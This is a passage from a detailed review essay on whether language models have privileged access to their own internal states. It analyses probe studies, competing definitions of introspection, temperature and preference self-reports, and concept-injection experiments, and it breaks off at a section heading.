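Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that, to a large extent, questions that are hard for one model are hard for others. They trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, then used it to predict whether answers by Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, were correct. It reached an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Phi-3-mini's record. The general predictor had eight times as many training examples, and both predictors were given the answers, so part of its success came from judging them. But it was also about 2 points more accurate than the specialised predictors when it was given only the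 questions.

Shared difficulty can therefore produce a tie whether or not a model also has information of its own. The separate scores in Xiao and colleagues' tables cannot show which is true, for the same reason that two scores of 800 could not.

### Probes on a model's own activations and on other models'

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with probes. Each of their three main models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, was in turn the target, and the probes predicted whether it would answer a question correctly. A self-probe read the target's own activations at the last token of the question, while an outside probe read another model's activations on the same question. Both trained on the same labels, which recorded whether the target answered correctly. The researchers also built outside probes on an embedding model, which turns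 text into numbers for search and comparison and does not answer questions.

The researchers used five sets of questions. TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and the researchers withheld the documents that usually accompany HotpotQA, so the models had to answer from memory. MATH and GSM1K contain math problems, which the models could solve with written reasoning. The probes were logistic regressions at every fifth layer, and the researchers averaged their AUCs over the layers. They then subtracted the AUC of the best outside probe from that of the self-probe.

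On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 83% of the questions in HotpotQA, 80% in TriviaQA, 77% in Mintaka, 82% in GSM1K and 72% in MATH. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this agreement can hide private information. A probe on Gemma's activations may detect that Gemma is about to succeed, and because Llama usually succeeds on the same questions, the probe predicts Llama well too. They therefore also scored the probes only on questions where exactly one of the target and the outside model was right. They did this by filtering the existing predictions, without retraining the probes.

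The table gives the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best outside probe. Asterisks mark advantages for the self-probe that were statistically significant.

| Questions | Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gemma | 0.017* | 0.018* | 0.021* | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| All | Llama | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| All | Qwen | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
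| Models differ | Gemma | 0.023* | 0.034* | 0.025* | −0.010 | −0.035 |
| Models differ | Llama | 0.032* | 0.018* | 0.020* | −0.011 | 0.012 |
| Models differ | Qwen | 0.016* | 0.015* | 0.015* | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the full sets, only Gemma's self-probes had an advantage, and only on factual questions. Gemma's activations were also unusually good for predicting the other models, so the advantage probably reflects the general quality of those activations. On the questions where the models differed, the self-probe did better in all nine factual comparisons but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The GSM1K results are especially uncertain because each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 problems, few enough for chance alone to move an AUC by about 0.04.

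More flexible probes (small neural networks) gave the same pattern. The researchers also added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which as a target had small advantages on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but none on Mintaka or in mathematics.

### Points of AUC and percentages of the gap

The paper summarises the factual advantage as about 5%. This is not a difference of 5 points in AUC. It refers to the "gap closed", which divides the difference by the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

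gap closed = (self-probe's AUC − outside AUC) / (1 − outside AUC).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference in AUC was 0.034 and the gap closed was 6.8%. Across the nine factual comparisons, the difference averaged 0.022 and the gap closed averaged 4.5%.

The two figures are enough to estimate roughly how good the probes were. If 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, that distance is 0.50, so the outside probe's AUC was about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53. By the same calculation, the best outside probes in the nine comparisons scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 and the self-probes between 0.50 and 0.57, all close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. On the full set of TriviaQA questions, the probes for Gemma scored about 0.73 and 0.75.

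Ashuach and colleagues attribute this fall to greater uncertainty on the questions where models differ. A simpler explanation is that difficulty shared by both models is no longer a useful signal on these questions. Suppose that a hard question divides both models' odds of success by the same factor. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is Llama rather than Gemma are Llama's odds of success divided by Gemma's, so the factor cancels out and difficulty doesn't help predict which model was right. The fall suggests that the probes had mostly been detecting this shared difficulty.

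Another experiment in the paper supports this. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave the target model only this list, and trained new probes on the resulting activations. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original probes' margin over chance. Whether a model knows the answer depends heavily on how familiar the names are, and another model can often judge that too.

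### How much of the gap the selection could explain

Selecting only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong may put the outside probe at a disadvantage. Imagine a probe that perfectly predicts from Gemma's activations whether Gemma will be right, and makes the same prediction for Llama. If the models are both right or both wrong on 80% of all questions, the probe is right about Llama 80% of the time. But on the selected questions it is always wrong, so its AUC is 0. A self-probe that guessed at random would have an AUC 0.5 higher, even though it contained no information.

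Real probes are far less accurate, but the same mechanism applies. On questions that exactly one model answers correctly, any predictor with an AUC of *x* for Llama's success has an AUC of 1 − *x* for Gemma's. The outside probe was trained on all the questions, where signs of Gemma's success usually go with Llama's success. On the selected questions, those signs instead indicate Llama's failure, so using them makes the probe less accurate.

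Suppose that Gemma and Llama are alike, that the activations of each contain a weak private signal, and that a self-probe reading this signal scores 0.51 on the selected questions. If the outside probe relies on Gemma's signal as heavily as Gemma's self-probe does, it scores 0.49 for Llama. The gap is then 0.02, about the size that Ashuach and colleagues report, and half of it comes from the penalty.

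The penalty's share of the gap could be smaller if the outside probe makes little use of Gemma's private signal. It could also be larger, because the penalty would only have to reverse the order of about two in every hundred pairs of questions to produce the average gap of 0.022. The published scores can't rule out that the penalty accounts for the whole gap in some comparisons. There could have been a penalty even though the outside probes mostly scored at or slightly above 0.5, because it may have cancelled only part of what they gained from other information, such as which subjects Llama is better at.

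The MATH results show how strongly the choice of problems can affect a score. The reported differences and percentages imply that Llama's self-probe had an AUC of about 0.7 on the full set but only about 0.4, worse than guessing, on the problems where the models differed. The probe and its predictions were the same in both cases, so the drop came entirely from the choice of problems. The best outside probe's AUC fell just as far, so the difference between the two probes stayed small.

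Ashuach and colleagues considered the related objection that harder questions might favour self-probes for reasons unrelated to private information. They reply that greater difficulty should affect both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes became much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. But the self-probes became much worse too. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe lost about 0.21 and the outside probe about 0.23. Their reply also doesn't address the penalty, which affects the two kinds of probe differently because the selection depends on the outside model's success.

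The researchers noticed that the outside model's signal reverses on the selected questions, and they gave this as their reason for not training on them. An outside probe trained on those questions could learn that signs of Gemma's success predict Llama's failure, so the signal that now lowers its score would have raised it. Ethayarajh and colleagues make the general point that a predictor trained on a whole dataset and scored on part of it does not measure the usable information in that part, because it was optimised for the whole.

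The self-probes also did better than probes on the embedding model, which answers no questions and so has no successes of its own to mislead a probe. This is some evidence that the penalty is not the whole explanation, though the paper defines its selected questions only for pairs of models that both give answers. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in early layers and began to grow at about layer 10 to 15. Both explanations predict this pattern. Ashuach and colleagues connect it with the retrieval of facts from memory, but if deeper layers contain more information about a model's own success, the penalty for reading another model's layers should also grow with depth.

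However, the penalty depends on private information, because it arises only if Gemma's activations contain more information about Gemma's success than about Llama's. The nine positive results are therefore reasonable evidence that activations contain some information specific to the model that produced them. It is much less certain how much they contain, and how much of it belongs to the target in each comparison. The significance tests add some uncertainty because they treat ten rounds of cross-validation as separate measurements, although any two rounds share most of their training data.

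A test with conditional usable information would not require selecting questions. Researchers could train two probes to predict Llama's success, one on Gemma's activations alone and the other on Gemma's and Llama's together, and compare their penalties on all the test questions. The models' frequent agreement would not put either probe at a disadvantage. Researchers would also need to replace Llama's activations with those of a third model, such as Qwen, because adding a second model's activations might improve the predictions whichever model they came from. If Llama's activations helped more than Qwen's, the difference would be evidence of information specific to Llama.

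### Information in activations and information in reports

Ashuach and colleagues trained classifiers to make every prediction in their study and never asked a model whether it would answer correctly. Their result therefore concerns what activations contain, and a model may be unable to put that information into words. Llama 3.1 8B, one of their three models, also took part in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment, where its stated confidence on TriviaQA was no better than chance and did not reflect even the shared difficulty that other models can detect.

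Xiao and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test of reporting, because their predictors were whole language models trained to answer "yes" or "no". The predictors tied, but the activations could still contain a small amount of private information. Fine-tuning may have failed to make the model use that information in its answers, or there may be too little of it to detect on MMLU, which mixes factual questions with mathematics and other subjects.

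To find out whether a target model's report uses private information, researchers could measure how many bits of information the model's activations add to outside predictions, and how many its report adds to the same predictions.

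## Which observer, and at what cost

How much a self-report adds to outside predictions depends on who makes those predictions and how much work they can do. Someone with a copy of Llama and a list of reference answers could run every trivia question, check the results and learn nothing more from Llama's stated confidence, while someone who has asked Llama only one question might learn a great deal from it. Researchers disagree about which of these observers a self-report must outperform to count as introspection, or whether it must outperform any.

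### Three definitions

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. This test does not compare the model with an observer. One of their examples fails it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed steps such as brainstorming and revision, and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it has no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the description most likely imitated human writers' accounts of their work.

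Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider this definition too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading he relies on, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must yield information about a model's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get it through any process that uses the same amount of computation or less. Faster hardware does not reduce the amount of computation a process uses.

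Belinda Li's definition, described earlier, compares a model with a second model that has equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. The first model may write out some reasoning before it explains itself, as long as the second could not reconstruct the explanation from that reasoning alone. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment comes close to meeting these conditions, because Qwen and Llama were trained on the same examples about each target. They tied, so by Li's standard neither model showed privileged access.

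### Ties with cheap and expensive probes

Suppose Llama's stated confidence and a probe on its activations predict equally well whether its answers are correct. The tie is irrelevant under Comșa and Shanahan's definition because it does not show whether Llama's internal state caused the stated confidence.

Song and colleagues' definition makes the verdict depend on how much computation the probe takes. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B multiplies each of 8,192 activations by a weight and adds up the results. Running Llama on a single token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each of its 70 billion weights. If Llama is going to answer the question anyway, the observer gets the activations with no extra computation. If not, the observer has to run the question through the model as far as the probed layer, but Llama has to process the same question, a request for its confidence and the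 words of its reply. The probe takes less computation in both cases, so the tie rules out introspection.

Now suppose the only probe that matches Llama's accuracy is a large network that takes more computation than Llama's report. Introspection is then still possible, as long as no method that takes less computation is as accurate. Song and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model infers a fact from its internal configuration and a third party would need a "computationally intensive probe" to discover it.

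No report can be more accurate than an ideal probe of the same activations, so a report can only improve on the probe by using less computation. Linear probes use very little computation, so if the ideal probe is linear, Llama could report everything its activations contain about a fact and still not count as introspecting. The more simply the activations encode a fact, the harder it is for a report to qualify. That is reasonable given Song and colleagues' practical aim of finding out whether asking a model could replace outside evaluation, because nobody needs to ask if a simple probe does as well. But it makes their definition a poor guide to whether the model can use information about itself.

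Li's definition is less clear about probes. As worded, it compares the model only with outside predictors that see just its inputs and outputs, so it is irrelevant whether a probe matches the model's accuracy about itself. But elsewhere in the same essay, she writes that an introspective model must beat outside methods at the same scale, including those that analyse activations.

| Definition | Tie with a cheap probe | Tie with an expensive probe |
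|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Song and colleagues | Rules out introspection | Leaves it possible if no cheaper method does as well |
| Li, if the rival has only inputs and outputs | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Li, if the rival may also use activations | Rules out privileged access | Leaves it possible |

### Whether to count labels and training

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe uses almost no computation per prediction once trained, but training it took about 160 labelled questions. If labelling a question takes about as much computation as a report, the probe uses as much as 160 reports before it makes its first prediction. An observer who needs 100 predictions would therefore save computation by asking Llama, while one who needs 10,000 would save by training the probe. If we count training under Song and colleagues' definition, the same Llama model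 could count as introspecting for one observer and not for the other.

A fair comparison must also count the model's own training, as well as the probe's. Binder and colleagues' models needed fine-tuning before they predicted themselves well, and every language model's general training took far more compute than training any probe. Li addresses this by requiring equal training resources, but that requirement is hard to apply to two models whose general training differed.

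Labels also require work that a measure of computation leaves out, such as people writing the reference answers. And an observer with thousands of graded answers from Llama arguably has special knowledge of the situation, which Song and colleagues' third party is not supposed to have. If so, a trained probe could not serve as that third party.

Which resources to count depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing between a probe and a self-report as a practical tool should count all of them, averaged over the number of predictions they expect to make. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can use information about itself learns more by giving the model and the probe the same labelled examples and comparing their accuracy as the number of examples grows.

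### Reports of sampling temperature

Song and colleagues tested their definition against Comșa and Shanahan's on a setting called the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The model first computes a score *u* for every token in its vocabulary. With temperature *T*, it then chooses token *i* with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / *T*).

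Low temperatures favour the most probable tokens, while high ones give improbable tokens a better chance.

Comșa and Shanahan found that Gemini Pro 1.0, when asked directly to estimate its temperature, usually replied that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". They accepted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had shaped the sentence and the sentence had led to the report. They did not measure how often such reports were right.

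Song and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They ran each of the nine combinations three times at every temperature from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real temperature, the models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. Three of the four also answered "HIGH" more often when the sentence was about an imaginary creature.

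In a second experiment, the researchers kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and of 1.5 or above. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with its subject and the kind of sentence requested, and asked whether it had been written at a high or low temperature. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither kind of judgement was better than chance.

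Barez and colleagues cite this result as evidence against privileged access, but neither the models nor the observers did better than chance. If both had been right 80% of the time, the result would have shown an ability that doesn't need privileged access, but at chance there is no ability to explain. The experimental design also makes chance accuracy likely for anyone who judges by style. Crazy and factual sentences were equally common at high and low temperatures, so a predictor that always answers "HIGH" for the crazy ones and "LOW" for the factual ones is right half the time. The models' reports also don't meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires a report to be accurate.

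Temperature is also an unpromising target for a test of access to activations. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if observers of the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. Temperature takes effect only after the model has computed its activations and scores for a token. It can influence later activations only through the token the model chooses, which observers can also read, so the activations encode the temperature only as far as the text does.

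Temperature can also affect a self-report by changing how the model chooses its answer. Suppose the sentence gives no clue, and at a temperature of 1 the model would answer "LOW" 70% of the time and "HIGH" 30%. It would then answer "HIGH" about 16% of the time at 0.5 and about 36% at 1.5. With equal numbers of trials at those two temperatures, it would be right about 60% of the time despite having no information about its temperature. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the observers answered at temperature 0, so only the self-reports could have benefited from this, and they still did no better than the observers.

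### How improbable a text is for the model that wrote it

A model could still have an advantage in reading the text, because it may be able to tell which words were unlikely choices for itself. For example, a model at temperature 1 might always give its preferred word a probability of 98% and one alternative 2%. It would then choose the alternative 0.04% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 7% at 1.5. At least one alternative would appear in 0.4% of its ten-word sentences at 0.5 and in 51% at 1.5. A reader who knows the model's preferences and answers "HIGH" whenever an alternative appears would be right about 75% of the time, while one who doesn't know whether the model prefers "big" or "large" may do no better than chance. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and at high temperatures they sometimes pick one that anybody would find odd.

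In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) estimated a text's temperature from a model's scores by finding the temperature at which the total score of the text's tokens equals the model's expected total. He tested the method on texts of 200 tokens, much longer than a single sentence. A model's scores on its own texts usually gave estimates close to the true temperature, except when that temperature was very low or very high. Scores from Qwen3-8B worked almost as well for texts by Qwen3-4B, while those from a small Gemma model were nearly useless for texts by Qwen3-14B. The advantage therefore extends to closely related models, as it did when Belinda Li and colleagues' models described features.

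Mikhaylovskiy used a program to do these calculations and did not ask the models for their temperature. There is some evidence that models compute a similar signal as they read. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's responses to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain of the next token when reading its own responses. The researchers also found that the models' activations represent how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions, and that this representation influences how certain the model is about the next token.

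A model may have such a signal and still not use it in a report. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the study's baseline of 90% and rarely answered "yes". Asvin G. and Lindsey did find that models could say when somebody else had written part of their response, but the models used a different mechanism for this from the one that made them more certain when reading their own text.

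Suppose a model learned to report its temperature from the probabilities it assigns to text, and did this better than other models could. Comșa and Shanahan would count this as introspection. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the answer would depend on who has the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of Llama can calculate the same probabilities by running the text through it once, which takes about as much computation as Llama itself uses to read the text. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4o, because its weights are not public. The same ability would therefore count as introspection in GPT-4o but not in Llama, unless "available to a third party" includes being available to OpenAI.

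### Reports of randomly assigned preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, chose a target fact that nobody could infer from a single conversation. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each a choice between options with five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every decision-maker they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The preferred option was the one with the higher weighted sum:

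score = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + ω₃*o*₃ + ω₄*o*₄ + ω₅*o*₅,

where *o*₁ to *o*₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale and ω₁ to ω₅ are the weights. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training examples never mentioned the weights, and Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

They then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see these choices, they asked the models to state the weights. Later they trained the models on correct statements about half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They also tested 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had learned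 no preferences, so the choices reflected whatever the models already assumed about such characters.

| Correlation between stated weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Stated after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Stated after further training on correct statements | 0.74 | 0.75 |
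| New decision-makers, before training on statements | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training on statements | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models serve as an outside baseline because they had the same general knowledge but had not seen the choices. Their correlations were near zero, which shows that general knowledge does not help in guessing random weights. The results for the new decision-makers are harder to interpret because an outsider could guess many ordinary preferences, and the researchers did not test how well.

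An observer who sees many of a model's choices can estimate its weights without asking for them. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights this way and scored the model's reports against them. No report could match these estimates better than the regression that produced them, so a fair comparison would have to estimate the observer's weights from a separate set of choices.

The earlier formula for learning an arbitrary direction from examples gives a rough estimate of how many choices the observer would need to match the models' reports. If five attributes vary independently and choices follow the weights exactly, estimates from *N* choices correlate with the true weights at about √(2*N* / (2*N* + 5π)). This is 0.34 for one choice, 0.53 for three and 0.75 for ten. The observer's estimates would therefore be about as accurate after three choices as the models' reports were after training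 on choices, and about as accurate after ten as their reports were after further training. Real choices are less consistent, so a real observer would probably need more.

Each stated weight was an average over ten separate requests. If a choice and a report take similar computation, an observer who used ten runs to collect choices would do about as well as the best-trained models and better than the others. By this rough calculation, the results do not establish introspection under Song and colleagues' definition. They could still establish it if a single report is nearly as accurate as the average of ten, because an observer with one choice would reach only about 0.34.

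Li's definition suggests also comparing GPT-4o's statements with GPT-4o mini's weights. Both models were trained on the same 5,000 choices, so each could have learned what the other would prefer. If GPT-4o's statements match both models' weights equally well, they may come from what both models learned about Macbeth. Each model also deviated somewhat from the assigned weights, so researchers could check whether its statements reflect its own deviations.

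The reports also may not meet Comșa and Shanahan's causal condition. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may, as a side effect, have taught the models to state the right weights without consulting the process that makes the choices. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this causal bypassing, because training changes both the preference and the report, but the report does not depend on the preference. The essay compares it to a person who correctly says that they use a certain mental shortcut because they have read that people generally do. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring as the model decides. Such knowledge could be accurate but become outdated if the preference changed for some other reason.

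### Privileged and peculiar access

The philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes privileged access from peculiar access, which these comparisons tend to merge. In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), he says people have privileged access to their mental states because their beliefs about those states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. They have peculiar access because they can learn about their own states in a way that does not work for anyone else's. Philosophers often use "privileged access" for both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* entry does.

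Neither kind of access implies the other. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne imagines a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races simply occur. No one else has this method, but it could be wrong most of the time. A person could also know more about themselves than others do without any special method, for example because they have watched their own behaviour every day for years.

Byrne thinks people usually find out what they believe by considering the world. If someone asks whether I believe there will be a third world war, I consider whether there will be one, and if I conclude that there will, I infer that I believe it. This inference is peculiar to my own case, because it would often mislead me about somebody else's beliefs. Self-simulation in language models is peculiar in the same way, because if Llama used it to predict GPT-4o, Llama would be wrong whenever the two models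 differ.

If an observer is as accurate as the model, that counts against the model having privileged access relative to that observer. The model could still have peculiar access, because two different methods can be equally reliable. Suppose an observer estimates Macbeth's weights from ten choices as accurately as GPT-4o states them. GPT-4o is then no more reliable than that observer, but the observer had to see the choices, while GPT-4o stated the weights without any of them in its prompt. Whether GPT-4o's method is peculiar to itself depends on whether GPT-4o mini could use what it learned from the same training to state GPT-4o's weights equally well.

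## Changing the activations while the prompt stays the same

In an ordinary run, the prompt determines a model's activations, so a capable enough reader of the prompt could predict anything the model might report about them. Experimenters can break this link by changing some activations during a run without changing the prompt. The fact the model has to report is then whether, where or how they intervened.

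### Why a prompt-only predictor is at chance

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin before each run. If it lands heads, she adds a list of numbers to the activations in one layer, and if it lands tails, she leaves them alone. Let *Y* be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin has nothing to do with the prompt *X*, so

I(*Y*; *X*) = 0,

while the activations *H*, which now depend on the coin as well as on the prompt, may contain up to one full bit about *Y*.

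Any predictor that has only the prompt will therefore get an AUC of 0.5, whether it is a small classifier or a second model with unlimited computation and thousands of labelled examples. This means researchers no longer have to search for the best prompt-only baseline. An ideal probe of the altered activations would still be at least as accurate as the model's own report.

Altered activations can make a model write strange things, so an observer who reads the output may do better than chance at detecting the change. The model can make the same inference from its own text. Its report shows an advantage over the observer only if it comes before the strange text or is more accurate than the observer's guess.

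An intervention may also change how readily a model says "yes". Experimenters include unaltered control runs to catch a model that always claims to notice something. For yes-or-no reports,

AUC = ½ + ½ × (hit rate − false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for unaltered runs. A model that always says "yes" scores 0.5. But a model that says "yes" to everything when disturbed, and only then, would score 1. To catch that, experimenters also need questions on other topics to which the right answer is "no".

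### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test of this kind that many others have adapted. He obtained a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording a Claude model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the runs with an injection, he added the vector to the activations at one layer from just before this question until the end of the reply.

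A reply counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 control trials. By the formula above, a 20% hit rate with no false alarms gives a modest AUC of 0.60, but a predictor given only the prompt could not have exceeded 0.50.

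Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. The model detected random vectors less often than concept vectors, noticing only 9 of 100 even at four times the usual strength. Detection also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

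In another experiment, Lindsey's prompts did not mention injection. The model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which do not appear in the transcript.

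### Ferrara's eight models

Ferrara tested eight openly available models from seven developers, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. His interventions had no meaning such as "bread". They altered activations by, for example, scaling them or setting them to zero, mostly in the residual stream at layer 16. Each trial began with an item from one of twelve ordinary test collections, such as a school math problem, followed by the question of whether anything in the model's computation had changed. The design had four conditions:

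| Condition | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Alters the chosen activations | |
| Control run | Asks the same question about the same item without altering anything | The model always gives the same answer |
| Matched random change | Applies a random direction that disturbs the model's predictions equally | The model notices any disturbance, not this one in particular |
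| Text-only observer | Shows the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model | The report comes from reading the text |

The main estimate comes from two of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which Ferrara tested at several strengths of intervention. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their reports had an AUC of about 0.5007. A statistical test puts any true advantage below 0.15 percentage points. The comparison of all eight models used only 508 pairs and also found no overall difference. In further trials on three models, he altered other parts of the network at layers 8 to 31, and the AUC was 0.504.

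These figures are so close to 0.5 partly because the answers hardly varied. In the comparison of eight models, every readable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, across 94 altered runs and 96 unaltered ones. In 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones, Mistral's answer was that something had changed. Thousands of further trials make such an estimate more precise but can't show whether a different question would have drawn out more information.

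The models did respond to some changes. Seven of the eight reported a change more often after the random changes than after the intended ones. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random change, 7% of runs with the intended one and 5% of unaltered runs. If we apply the formula to the random changes, GLM's reports have an AUC of about 0.67, though this is approximate because Ferrara did not calculate these rates from matched pairs. He interprets the pattern as a response to disturbance in general rather than to the particular thing he altered. But if the target fact is whether somebody changed the activations, a response to disturbance is a correct report, and no reader of the prompt could have made it. His finding that no model beat chance therefore applies only to the intended interventions.

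### Controls that were only partly in place

The random changes were supposed to disturb the model's next-token predictions as much as the interventions did. Ferrara achieved this only for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the two effects differed by about 1%. For Mistral, the random changes had about a 40% larger effect than the interventions. For the other six models, he fixed the size of the random change but did not match its effect to that of the intervention.

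He had planned three text-only observers: an unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model and a classifier trained on the outputs. His main results use only the copy, which is the weakest of the three. When the question came straight after the test item, the model had not yet written anything, so the observer had only the prompt. He also planned to ask some questions after a real delay, but in the trials he ran, he only removed the earlier text from the prompt.

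The random changes and the observers both test whether good reports have another explanation, so gaps in them matter little when the result is negative. Unreadable answers are a bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B often ran out of space before answering, and the smallest Qwen model rarely gave an answer in the required form, so they contributed only 12 and 10 pairs, respectively. Unreadable answers were also more common in altered runs than in unaltered ones, so leaving them out may bias the comparison. Counting them as failures to report a change moved the main estimate below chance.

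### What the probes found

Ferrara trained linear probes to tell altered runs from unaltered ones in Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each probe was trained on 144 sets of activations and tested on 48 others. The Qwen probe classified 46 of the 48 correctly (95.8%), and the Mistral probe 36 (75.0%). He then trained 200 probes per model on shuffled labels, and none did as well. Probes that read the activations a few layers later made no errors, so the intervention was still detectable beyond the layer where he made it.

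Chance-level reports can mean that the activations contain no information about the target fact, or that they contain information the reports don't convey. The probes rule out the first explanation for these two models. Measured by the extraction ratio, the reports recovered almost none of the information that a linear probe could. Ferrara did not train probes for the other six models, so their reports might have failed because the activations contained little information about the target fact.

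The probes were trained on labelled examples of altered activations, but the models were not. To test whether labels would help a model report interventions, Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 800 examples, half of them with an intervention. He then tested it on 100 runs with new interventions and 100 without, and it answered all 200 correctly. Qwen can therefore learn to report the trace of an intervention after brief training. The training may have created this ability, so the result does not show that the original model already had it. The test also covered only one kind of intervention, replacing the activations for the first three tokens with a random direction.

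The original Qwen's replies also contained some information about whether its activations had been altered. It always answered "no", but the confidence it stated averaged 0.86 in unaltered runs and 0.62 in altered ones, and separated the two with an AUC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such estimates, so chance may have inflated it, and a general disturbance might lower a model's confidence in any answer. Still, a researcher who had recorded only the "no" would have concluded that the intervention had not affected the reply.

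### Signals that fade before the answer

The wording of a prompt can also determine whether information about an intervention reaches the model's report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations during the first exchange of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model could detect it only from traces in the stored activations. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so it contained no clues.

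With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

They also used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the next-token predictions the model would make if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" could approach 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The network had apparently turned the trace of the injection into something close to an answer, which later layers weakened.

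The effect of a prompt is hard to predict. The model's best accuracy, 84%, came from a vaguely worded question after meaningless filler text. For Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Some of the extra "yes" answers may also be unrelated to detection. Injections raised the probability of "yes" by as much as 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed it on obvious factual questions.

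A model whose reports are no better than chance on one question in one format might therefore report more accurately if the question or format were changed.

### Confusing injections with manipulated prompts

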